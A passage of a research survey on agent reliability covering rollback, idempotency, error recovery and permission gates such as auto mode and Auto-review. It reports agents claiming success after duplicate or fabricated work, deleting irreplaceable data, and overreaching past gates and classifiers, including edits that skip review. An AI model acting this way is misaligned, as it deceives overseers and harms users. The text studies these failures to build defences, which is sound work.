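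The comparison favours Cordon, because Chen and colleagues wrote both the workflows and the programs that imitated the other defences. They built the workflows by combining nine types of defence with five risks that show up across several steps, the kind of risk Cordon was designed to catch. Even if the workflows were a random sample of real violations, 45 successes out of 45 would be consistent with a miss rate of up to about 6%. The result is good evidence that checking a task as a whole can catch risks that checking single actions misses, but it is little evidence of how often Cordon would miss something in real use.

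A separate test measured rollback on five scripted failures, each repeated three times. Cordon's median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds, and the task could continue correctly in all 15 trials. Restoring files with Git took 10.99 milliseconds and left a median of 73 unwanted differences, and the task could not continue correctly in any trial. With a more thorough Git cleanup, it could continue in 12. Cordon's rollback is fast because it only has to discard a shadow copy, and Cordon does most of its work earlier. When the failed step and the check that the task could continue are included, Cordon's median was 179 milliseconds, compared with 100 to 111 for the Git methods, though all of these times are tiny compared with a model call.

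Cordon didn't noticeably reduce success on ordinary tasks. Runs of the 45 risky workflows averaged 31.4 seconds with Cordon when every request was approved, and 25.6 seconds without it.

### What an agent loses by waiting

An agent can't see the effects of an action until the action runs. If Cordon held the switch (S6) in its outbox, the agent couldn't watch the live application before deciding whether to send the notice. A long task therefore needs several commits. In the database move, the agent could commit the finished copy, then the switch, then the notice, then the deletion, with a check before each.

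*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis et al., 2026) reduces the problem by treating actions differently according to how reversible they are. In its travel example, the system reserves the flight, hotel and car immediately, because it can cancel them and the agent needs the real confirmations. It holds back only the confirmation email and tells the agent that the email is queued. If the flight reservation fails, the system cancels the other reservations and never sends the email. Atomix also waits to commit until all earlier work on the same flight or hotel has finished, so two agents that share a booking don't overwrite each other's changes.

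In a test with 1,000 emails, half of them invalid, Atomix sent all 500 valid ones and none of the others. This result depends on the developer labelling email as irreversible. If the developer labelled it reversible by mistake, Atomix would send it at once and look for a way to cancel it later.

Holding actions back helps most with the few that can't be cancelled, and less with recovery in general. When Mohammadi and colleagues made 30% of tool calls fail in a simulated shop, Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, and a method that replays work from checkpoints finished 16. Most of the other methods, including ordinary saga compensation, finished two or fewer.

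### Idempotency keys

Sometimes neither the agent nor the harness knows whether an action happened. For example, the agent may ask a payment service to charge a customer and get no reply. The request may have been lost, or the service may have made the charge and its reply was lost. The agent could therefore charge the customer twice if it tries again, or not at all if it gives up.

An idempotency key lets a caller retry a request without repeating the action, if the service supports it. (An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once.) The key is a unique label that the caller attaches to the request, and the service stores it with its response. When the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored response. The payment company Stripe also rejects a request that reuses a key with different details, such as a new amount.

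In S7, the harness could give each email its own key. If the mailing stopped halfway through 50,000 customers, the agent could restart the list, and the mail service would use the keys to skip everyone who had already received the notice.

Idempotency keys prevent duplicate actions only if the caller sends the same key when it retries. An ordinary program does this by resending its stored request. An agent writes a new request each time, and restoring a checkpoint makes this worse by removing the first request from its context. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an agent that pays Bob $500 with a freshly generated reference number. A later step crashes, the harness restores the checkpoint from before the payment, and the agent pays again with a new number. The bank processes both as separate transactions, so Bob receives $1,000. Setting the model's temperature to zero doesn't reliably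 prevent this, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change its output.

One test used Claude Code running the open model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that detected repeated reference numbers. All 10 runs with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the 10 runs without one did. The test was small and covered only one model, but the difference is hard to attribute to anything except the restore. Someone could also trigger a restore on purpose to repeat a payment or reuse an approval, so services should keep their own record of what has already been used.

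Zheng and colleagues also found reports of related faults in 12 agent frameworks and tools. Users of LangGraph reported tools that ran again when a workflow resumed, and users of CrewAI reported repeated emails. Some of the faults are ordinary bugs that involve no restore. Since the reports come from users, they show that the problem occurs in practice but not how often.

ACRFence, the proposed fix, would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible call outside the checkpoint. After a restore, a small model would compare each new call with the log. If the call meant the same as an earlier one, ACRFence would return the old response. If it differed in substance, for example in the recipient, ACRFence would block it until the agent explicitly started a new branch of work. Zheng and colleagues haven't built or tested the system, and the comparison could misclassify a repeated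 call as new, or a new call as a repeat, such as when a user wants to pay Bob $500 twice.

The harness could more simply create the keys itself. It could build each key from the task, step and recipient, as in "customer move, S7, customer 1042", and store it outside the checkpoint. After a restore, the agent would then send the same key even if it worded the email differently. The harness would have to keep step names fixed when the agent changes its plan, or the keys would change.

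### Duplicates without a restore

Agents also repeat actions when their context is intact. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran 25,930 tests with six simulated services, including payments, email and software deployment, and disrupted requests in twelve ways. A ledger recorded every effect, so a double charge counted as a duplicate even if the agent refunded it.

When a service completed a request but its reply was lost, the strongest models almost always checked before trying again, and they duplicated the action in only 0.5% of cases. When the request was delayed and would go through later, the same models duplicated the action in 56% of cases. When the network delivered one request twice, the action was duplicated in 74% of cases, because the agent saw no sign of a problem that would lead it to check.

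Li proves that better models can't fully solve the second problem. Suppose an email request times out and the mail service doesn't accept keys. The request may be lost, or it may be stuck in a queue and go through δ seconds later. Until then, every check will find no such email in either case. An agent that always completes the task when the request is lost must send the email again within some time T. Because it can't tell the two cases apart, it will also send again when the request is only delayed. If δ is longer than T plus the time a new email takes to appear in the records, the customer gets two emails.

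Waiting works if the longest possible delay is known and short. When every delayed request went through after 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking avoided duplicates and completed the task in 99% of cases. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a harness that waited up to an hour succeeded in only 84% of cases, and a run took 50 minutes on average. With keys on every request, added automatically if the agent omitted them, 94% succeeded in an average of 1.5 minutes.

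When Li changed the services so that every risky request accepted a key, agents attached one in 98% of the disrupted runs, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In the delayed cases, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The duplicates came from runs where the first request had no key or the agent changed the key, for example by appending "-retry1". Agents could usually copy the original key because it was still in their context, but a restore removes that context.

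Some common safeguards made things worse. Many software libraries automatically retry failed requests without notifying the model. With these retries, every action happened exactly once in 50% of runs, down from 72% without them. Checking the result of a request could also mislead the models. The strongest ones duplicated requests more often when they could look up the result (28% to 31%) than when they couldn't (13%), because without a lookup they usually asked a person.

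The agents seldom realised what they had done. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that the task was complete.

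## Do agents notice their mistakes in time to recover?

A checkpoint or compensating action helps only after a mistake is noticed. In the database move, step S4 checks for damaged names, but most mistakes have no dedicated check. For those, the agent has to notice a warning, an odd value or a result that doesn't fit, and then fix the right thing.

### What noticing is worth

Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, a checker catches a failed step with probability d, and a single retry then succeeds with probability r. The chance that the step ends up right is

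p + (1 − p)dr,

which replaces p in the earlier formula p^n. With p = 0.99, that formula gave a 100-step task a 37% chance of success. If the checker catches 90% of errors and a retry is as good as a first attempt, success rises to about 90%. If only 30% of retries succeed, it reaches about 48%.

The formula uses only the product of detection and repair, so being good at one doesn't make up for being bad at the other. In the 48% case, even a checker that caught every error would raise success to only about 50%.

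The formula assumes that retries are independent, but an agent usually retries with the same belief that caused the error. It also assumes that the checker never rejects good work. If the checker wrongly rejects 10% of correct steps, and the agent redoes them with the usual 99% chance of success, the 90% falls to about 81%. Also, the agent can retry only steps that it can undo, which excludes S7.

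### Evidence that nobody used

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of six systems in which several agents share the work. Most of the runs (88) came from Who&When, a public collection in which agents answer questions by browsing the web, reading files and writing code. An instance of Claude read each run in full and traced the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. It recorded where the fault entered, whether anything in the run contradicted it, who noticed it and what they did.

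The error occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 42% of runs, the error was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In 26%, the agent fabricated something, such as the result of a lookup it never made, and in another 11%, it misread or dropped an observation.

In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed. In 60 of those (88%), an agent had the evidence in its input and didn't act on it. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent, assigned to verify a list of gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

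An agent, tool or checker flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%). Agents responded in 34 runs, mostly with a retry or a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it.

That zero follows from how the faults were chosen. Every run in the sample failed, and Wang and colleagues traced only faults that lasted until the failure, so a fully repaired fault could not have counted. The agents did repair other errors. In 11 runs, the step that human annotators had marked as decisive came before the fault that Claude traced, and in most of these the agents had fixed the mistake the annotators had marked.

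Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have followed the same faulty instructions. In the remaining four, the error had already spread to the agents' shared state.

The study has serious limits. A language model did all the annotation, and Wang and colleagues don't report how well it agrees with human readers using the same protocol. The systems are also older. In 55% of the runs of one of them, Magentic-One, a content filter stopped the coordinating model, and the harness supplied a final answer that no agent had written. Some of those agents might have recovered if the run had continued. In 92 of the 95 runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so the results provide little evidence about mistakes like sending a notice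 in error.

### How long a mistake stays hidden

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,794 runs of command-line coding agents, 1,184 of which failed. The runs cover seven models, mostly from 2025, in three harnesses. Two people checked every failed run and marked the decisive error (median about step 7), the point after which the agent never got back on course (about step 12), and the first visible sign of trouble (about step 16). The median length of these runs was 27 steps.

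In one run, an agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it had worked. It then wrote every page in the wrong folder. It saw the message "not a git repository" only at step 23, when it tried to save the work with Git.

The median gap between the decisive error and the point of no return was one step. But the annotators placed the point of no return based on whether the agent recovered, not whether it could have. In the website run they put it at step 6, although the agent could still have moved its pages into the repository at step 23. The gap therefore measures how quickly agents settle into a mistake, and may understate how long the mistake stays fixable.

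Most successful runs (71%) also contained at least one error, so making mistakes didn't distinguish failed runs from successful ones. Visible error signals were about equally common in both groups (74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones). The agent responded to a signal in 92% of the successful runs, but it responded before the point of no return in only 37% of the failed runs. Part of this gap arose because the first signal in failed runs often came after that point.

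In 58% of failed runs, the agent ignored, forgot or misread information that was available to it, so most decisive errors didn't come from a lack of skill. The largest single cause, at 31%, was acting on an unchecked assumption. Creating the new column in S2 on the assumption that no name contains an accent is the same kind of mistake.

### How often agents recover

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,518 agent runs in software repair, command-line tasks and biological data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. Agents then failed the task in 69.5% of cases and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake by themselves in only about one run in seven.

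Agents' recovery didn't always depend on noticing the mistake. In software repair, agents' written reasoning showed no awareness of the mistake in 76% of cases, yet they completed 72% of the tasks. On command-line tasks, they usually noticed their mistakes but completed only 19% of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback from the environment, because a failing test reveals an error the agent missed and a passing test confirms the repair. That is plausible, but the command-line tasks may also have been harder. Rahman and colleagues call these comparisons directional because the samples are smaller.

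Mistakes also clustered. In software repair, 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. Some of this gap is probably because difficult tasks produce more errors throughout.

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) report a more hopeful figure in *When to Intervene?*, where agents resolved 725 of 1,403 errors (52%) without outside help. The share ranged from 33% on web tasks to 66% for the best of three models on desktop tasks. But Duan and colleagues count an error as resolved once the local obstacle is gone, even if the task later fails, whereas Rahman and colleagues count recovery only if the whole task succeeds. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) counts recovery only if the same next actions would produce the same results as they would from the intended state. By that test, it finds that computer-use agents lack both the tendency and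 the ability to recover by themselves.

Duan and colleagues conclude that outside help should go first to the errors that agents are unlikely to fix, since agents fix many of the rest within a few steps. This makes sense while the agent is drafting the notice, but not just before S8, where the company could lose its only good copy of the data while waiting to see whether the agent corrects itself.

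Serious damage can also go unnoticed when an agent completes its task. In one run, an agent that had run out of disk space cleared the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The run still counted as solved. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions like this, 75% of them irreversible.

### Error messages and wrong answers

Agents notice mistakes more reliably when a tool returns an error message than when it returns a plausible but wrong value. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, inserted one fault into each of many runs with six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Agents treated the fault as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no inserted fault, so some of the apparent detections may be coincidence.

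Some wrong values show no sign of being wrong. Kraishan changed numbers by 20% to 60%, and an account balance of $140 looks as ordinary as one of $100. To notice the error, the agent would have to read the balance again or find it somewhere else.

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can also work around a fault. They built 400 tasks from simulated tools and made a chosen tool fail in one of four ways. Recovery meant retrying the tool after a temporary fault, switching to another tool, or stopping if no other route existed. The table gives averages over nine models, all of which were warned in the prompt that tools might fail.

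| What the tool returns | What happens on a retry | Recovery rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An error message | It works | 81% |
| An error message | It fails again | 38% |
| A wrong result | The result is correct | 28% |
| A wrong result | The result is still wrong | 18% |

The first and third rows need the same repair, a single retry, so most of the 53-point difference between them must come from whether agents notice the fault. The second row shows that agents also struggle with visible faults when the repair requires a different route.

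Zhu and colleagues used a prompt that warned agents about possible faults and described ways to recover. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it raised task success from 7% to 43% when a tool returned one wrong result, compared with about 70% when nothing failed. In Kraishan's experiment, a line asking agents to check each result made no difference to error detection. That instruction was less specific, but the models and tasks also differed.

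Larger models alone may not solve this. Among six open models, ordinary task success rose by 18 percentage points with a tenfold increase in size, but recovery rose by only 5. Six models from several companies are weak evidence of a trend, though.

Agents also often miss mistakes they inherit. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tests agents that take over a desktop task after someone else has made an error. Wang and colleagues report that the best agent recognised that something was wrong in only 44% of cases.

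### Why a new plan can keep the old mistake

An agent replans from its goal and its current beliefs, so if a false belief caused the failure, the new plan has the same flaw. Wang and colleagues found this repeatedly in runs where the coordinating agent noticed it was stuck in a loop. The new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief, and the loop returned in another form.

In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, an agent had to create a shared folder at a fixed location. It tried to use sudo, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and got the message "sudo: not found". This meant only that sudo wasn't installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission.

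The agent's next command created the folder without sudo and then, if that worked, used sudo to add a user group. The same error appeared. The second step ran only because the first had succeeded, so the error was evidence that the agent had permission to create the folder, but the agent took it as confirmation that it didn't. This false belief shaped its plan, its repair and its final check. The agent eventually built the folder in its own home directory, checked the settings there and found them correct.

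Agents that kept repairing the wrong problem accounted for 24% of failed runs but 39% of all the steps taken after the point where recovery was no longer possible. In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success on fabricated evidence, and most of the fabrication began at or after that point.

A change of plan is weak evidence that an agent understands what went wrong. Kraishan compared models that write out long reasoning before acting with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models changed their plan more often after a fault (by 10.4 percentage points) but noticed the fault less often (by 9.3 points) and recovered no more often.

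In the database move, suppose the agent's notes wrongly say that the old table contains only unaccented letters. When S4 fails, the agent might blame the connection and copy the rows again in smaller batches, then change the export format. Each plan would recreate the same column. The agent first has to withdraw the note and every decision that relied on it, as Doyle's truth maintenance system did. AgentRewind's note to an earlier self can include such a correction, but in its tests an external checker had pointed out what was wrong.

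### Four ways to catch a false belief

For each failed run, Wang and colleagues judged which controls would have detected the error and been able to act on it, and which one was the most direct. Several controls could count for the same run.

| Remedy | In the database move | Reaches | Most direct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests | Compare every name character by character | 20 of 95 runs | 8 |
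| Independent judge | Have another model read the copying log for warnings | 70 of 95 runs | 11 |
| Re-reading the environment | Search the old table for accented letters before S2 | 41 of 95 runs | 17 |
| Recording each fact's source | Note that "no accents" came from the first 100 rows | 36 of 95 runs | 20 |

These counts are judgements about finished runs. Nobody reran the agents with the controls in place.

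Tests have the best evidence, because software agents often recover even though they overlook their own mistakes. Tests apply to few of the runs here, mainly because most of the tasks were open questions with nothing to run. A test also checks only what its author thought of, so one that only counted rows in S4 would miss the damaged names.

In theory, an independent judge could cover the most runs, but actual judges do much worse. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in complete runs. The best model found the exact step in 27% of failed software runs and 32% of failed command-line runs. Accepting answers within three steps of the mistake raised the best results to about half. Recognising that a run had failed was easier, but Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32% of failed software runs. GPT-5.5 caught 82%, but 39% of the runs it flagged were fine.

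Judging a run in progress is even harder. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginnings of runs and say whether it was already too late for the agent to recover. The model caught 18% of the runs where it was too late when given only the task's name, and 29% when also given the main requirements. It rarely said it was too late while recovery was still possible. A judge therefore needs at least the requirements, such as "every name must match exactly", and preferably evidence that the agent didn't use. A judge that reads only the agent's summary will probably accept the agent's false belief.

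Training can improve a model that judges agents' runs. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on runs with labelled mistakes. Using Scout to choose the best of several attempts raised success on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%. This works for tasks that an agent can repeat in separate copies of the environment, but not for actions such as sending a notice to real customers.

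Re-reading the environment is often the easiest remedy, since one query would have revealed the accented letters. It fails when the agent can't observe the relevant fact, or when nothing prompts it to check its belief. The harness can help with the second problem by requiring the agent to re-read the environment before particular steps, whatever it believes.

Recording sources works best against fabrication. A harness that only stores claims with a source would have rejected most of the invented facts in the 95 runs. Recording sources also makes weak evidence visible. If an agent records "no accents in the first 100 rows" instead of "no accents", a reader can see that it may not have checked the rest. But an agent can accurately record a source that is itself wrong, so recording and re-reading work better together.

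By the same measure, plain checkpoints would have reached only one run, even though restoring the agent's state would have been enough in 35. A checkpoint lets the agent return to an earlier state but doesn't detect when it needs to.

### Agents in teams check less

Adding more agents could provide independent checks. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. The agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

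With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less with the other two models. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they found it. Each coder tended to work only on its own part.

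Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the average gap. This is a statistical association. The model that labelled the behaviours also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to quote evidence for every label. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gaps were smaller (3 to 17 points) and the three behaviours accounted for less of them.

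Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when their instructions stressed safety, and neither did a group chat. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification, and one agent was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any file. In the database move, the agent that runs S4 might otherwise treat the damaged names as a problem for whichever agent ran S3. Someone has to be responsible for the customer data from S1 to S8 and have the authority to stop the switch.

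## How does a system decide which actions to stop?

Agents often overlook their own mistakes, so some actions need a check before they run. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026. Sixteen limited what an agent could reach, 15 asked for approval during a run, and 14 let users write rules about what the agent may do.

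### Block, allow or ask

The gate that Huang and Zhou describe applies its blocking rules first, so neither its allow rules nor a person can overrule them. For the database move, the full set of rules might look like this.

| Step | Can someone undo it? | Worst likely damage | Gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S1, S4 (read, compare) | Nothing to undo | Customer data ends up in a log | Allow, with a read-only account |
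| S2, S3 (create, copy) | Yes | Some wasted hours | Allow, on the new database only |
| S5 (draft notice) | Yes | A lost draft | Allow |
| S6 (switch) | Easily, until customers save new data | The application stops working | Ask |
| S7 (send notice) | No | Every customer reads a false notice | Ask |
| S8 (delete old table) | Only from a backup | The company loses customer records | Ask, and block if there is no backup |

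The company would also forbid a few actions that aren't in the plan, such as deleting backups.

A short calculation shows why the same doubt should stop one action and not another. Let p be the chance that the user wouldn't want the action, L the loss if it runs anyway, and c the cost of stopping an action that the user did want. Stopping it is cheaper on average when pL is greater than (1 − p)c, which means when

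p > c / (c + L).

If an interruption costs 5 minutes and recovering the old table would take 40 hours, the gate should stop S8 whenever p exceeds about 0.2%. For a draft notice that takes 10 minutes to rewrite, the threshold is 33%.

Fixed rules are predictable, but many of them only match text. Anthropic warns that a rule requiring approval for commands that begin with "git push" misses the same command when the agent puts an option between the two words. Similarly, a rule against the database command DROP TABLE would miss it if the agent ran a script containing the command. It is safer to give the agent a database account that can't delete the old table, and to grant that permission only when someone approves S8.

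### Written instructions and enforced rules

Many teams write instructions such as "never delete production data" in a file that the agent reads when it starts. In Claude Code, these instructions influence what the model attempts, but as Anthropic explains, they don't change what the harness allows.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested a 278-word rules file alongside an enforced gate, a simple filter with no model in it that blocked and logged forbidden requests to a simulated service. Three coding agents worked in small repositories that contained temptations to break the rules. In one, the approved route to a service rejected requests, while an old route marked "do not use" still worked.

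The agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of 90 gated steps, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. One agent, OpenCode running a DeepSeek model, made all the attempts, and the gate blocked every forbidden request. In another 45 runs, the agents had no gate and a neutral file the same length as the rules file. Forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of those runs.

The gate's perfect record follows from its design, because it blocked a fixed list of routes that were the agents' only way to reach the service. The results for the rules file are inconclusive because the difference between three attempts and two is too small to interpret, and an error in Dhuri's script meant that no runs with the rules file tested those routes without the gate.

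The rules file also gave conflicting instructions. One line required idempotency keys, while another required the agent to do exactly what the task asked. Codex added the keys, and its pass rate on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other agents mostly followed the task, and their scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

Enforced limits have drawbacks too. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 89 command-line tasks with and without operating-system restrictions. The strictest policy let agents reach only listed network addresses and write only to a few folders, and it prevented them from gaining administrator rights. Under this policy, success fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. The policy made seven of the tasks impossible, which could explain up to about 8 points of each drop in success.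 The agents learned of the limits only when commands failed, so describing the limits at the start might reduce the remaining losses.

### How auto mode works

A fixed rule can't tell whether a user who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" means only the branches on their own computer or also those that colleagues share. Claude Code's auto mode leaves such decisions to a second model, called the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes three tiers:

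1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads, run immediately. So do commands that match the user's own narrow allow rules. Auto mode ignores very broad ones, such as a rule that allows any Python script.
2. File edits inside the project folder also run immediately, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project folder.

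The classifier, which was then Claude Sonnet 4.6, works in up to two stages. In the first, it gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the same model reads the same input again, reasons at length, and makes the final decision. The second stage can only release actions that the first one stopped, so it reduces false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through.

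The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve an action. In its tests, including explanations and results made the classifier worse at catching overreach, where the agent pursues the user's task by taking actions the user didn't authorise. When given only the tool calls, the classifier caught more overreach but also blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

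Without tool results, the classifier can't tell whether an agent that cancels job "abc123" found that name in a list of the user's jobs or made it up.

The classifier checks the action against more than 20 blocking rules, then a short list of exceptions, then the user's request. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user to step in. If no user is present, it ends the run.

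### What auto mode's error rates mean

A gate's false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. Anthropic measured the false-positive rate on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and the false-negative rate on 52 real cases of overreach.

| | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
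| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had approved. One user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request, a proposed set of code changes, and the classifier treated that request as permission to overwrite the branch's history. In the database move, it might treat "finish the migration" as permission for S8.

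The number of false alarms also depends on how rare dangerous actions are. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. The full gate blocks about 8 of them and misses 2. It also blocks 0.4% of the other 9,990, which is about 40 harmless actions. In general, if a share π of actions is dangerous, the gate catches a share t of those, and its false-positive rate is f, then the share of blocks that are correct is

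πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

Here, 17% of blocks are correct, so about five of every six are false alarms. If 100 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, 68% of blocks would be correct.

The second stage reduces false alarms. In the same example, the first stage alone would catch about 9 of the 10 dangerous actions but raise roughly 850 false alarms. Adding the second stage removes about 800 of those false alarms but lets through about one more dangerous action.

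A false alarm in auto mode usually leads to just one retry, in which the agent tries another approach. Misses matter more for a step like S8, where a one-in-six chance of allowing an unauthorised deletion is far too high. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

### How Codex's Auto-review differs

OpenAI's Codex relies first on a sandbox that restricts which files and network addresses a command can reach. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a separate Codex agent reviews requests that would otherwise wait for a person, mostly requests to go beyond those restrictions. Anything the sandbox already allows runs without review.

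*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using 10,000 agent actions from inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 went to auto-review, which approved 713 and rejected 7. After a rejection, the agent found a safer way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

The reviewer gets more information than auto mode's classifier did in March. It can read tool results and occasionally runs read-only checks, so it could look up who owns job "abc123". It doesn't see the agent's hidden reasoning. Codex interrupts the agent after three rejections in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

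In Trębacz and colleagues' tests, Auto-review rejected 0.9% of real requests to leave the sandbox and missed 9.7% of overreaching actions. The overreaching actions were synthetic, and the 0.9% excludes the many actions that never needed review, so these figures don't show whether Auto-review is better or worse than auto mode.

The approach also depends on where the user draws the boundary. In the database move, the database is outside the sandbox, so the first connection would need approval. But if the user has already permitted all connections to the database server, the agent can delete the old table without review.

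### Why an independent test found far more misses

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April with AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, or clean up files and code branches. Each request had a clear purpose but unclear targets or risks, and a reference answer defined what the agent was allowed to change. Agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of the unauthorised ones.

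In 93 of the 253 actions (36.8%), the agent edited a file inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without review, so these actions never reached the classifier. For example, when the usual clean-up tool wasn't available, agents edited the files that recorded the system's state. Of the actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

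In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reran the benchmark on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and on Qwen Code, a similar agent. Each gate then judged the same recorded actions twice, first with the original request and then with a sentence stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch.

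| Gate | Unauthorised actions missed during the run | Missed when judged again | Missed with the limits stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 54% | 67% | 8% |
| Codex | 93% | 92% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 80% | 20% |

The added sentence helped so much because 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results. In one example, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the reference answer, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention this. No reviewer, human or model, could have known the rule, although a careful one might have asked whose files the user meant.

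With the original requests, the gates blocked authorised actions about as often as unauthorised ones, so they weren't simply lenient. When the limits were stated, they blocked 2% or 3% of authorised actions, down from between 10% and 42%.

Most of the gap between 17% and 81% therefore comes from what each test counted. Anthropic's 52 cases were actions that someone had recognised as overreach, often from the action itself. AmPermBench counted any change outside a reference answer, which neither the agent nor the gate had seen, and its total included file edits that the classifier didn't review. The 81% figure is a reason to be careful with vague requests and unreviewed edits, but it is a poor estimate of how often auto mode lets through an obviously dangerous command.

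The 54% isn't clear evidence of improvement since April. It covers only actions that reached the classifier, so it should be compared with 70.3%. It is also based on only 24 unauthorised actions, and Claude Code's gate missed 13, 10 and 16 of them in three rounds of judging.

Stating the limits helped the agents even more than the gates did. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the limits stated in an extra sentence, the agents proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs. But these sentences came from the reference answers, so they were complete and correct, and a user's own instructions may not be.

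A stated rule is of limited use if the gate lacks the information to determine whether it applies. For example, a command to cancel job "abc123" doesn't show who owns the job. In a common test procedure with several models, adding tool results didn't reduce misses when the requests were vague, but it cut them from 9% to 2% when the limits were explicit.

Codex's reviewer sometimes approved actions that it had rated low on authorisation. In one round with the limits stated, it gave 30 unauthorised actions a low authorisation rating and a medium risk rating, then approved 16 of them. In nearly every case, its written reasons mentioned that the action was small, limited or reversible. Those qualities make a mistake less worrying, but they don't give the agent permission to act.

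### What has changed in auto mode

Auto mode became the default on several Claude plans on 14 August, after a study in which it stopped more dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also describes new information that the classifier receives. Before a Git command that could discard unsaved work, its input includes which files have unsaved changes. Before the agent uploads code, the classifier checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. The classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, even if the user requests it.

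According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the classifier now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, and an action doesn't run if the reviewing server returns no verdict. Users can also write rules that always trigger a prompt for a particular command, whatever the classifier would decide.

Anthropic explains that the classifier also reads the project's instruction file, so a line such as "delete only tables that the user has named" reaches both the agent and its gate. Written instructions are therefore more useful here than they were for the agents in Dhuri's test, but the gate still has to interpret them correctly. For S8, a rule that always prompts the user is safer, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

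### Judging what a command does

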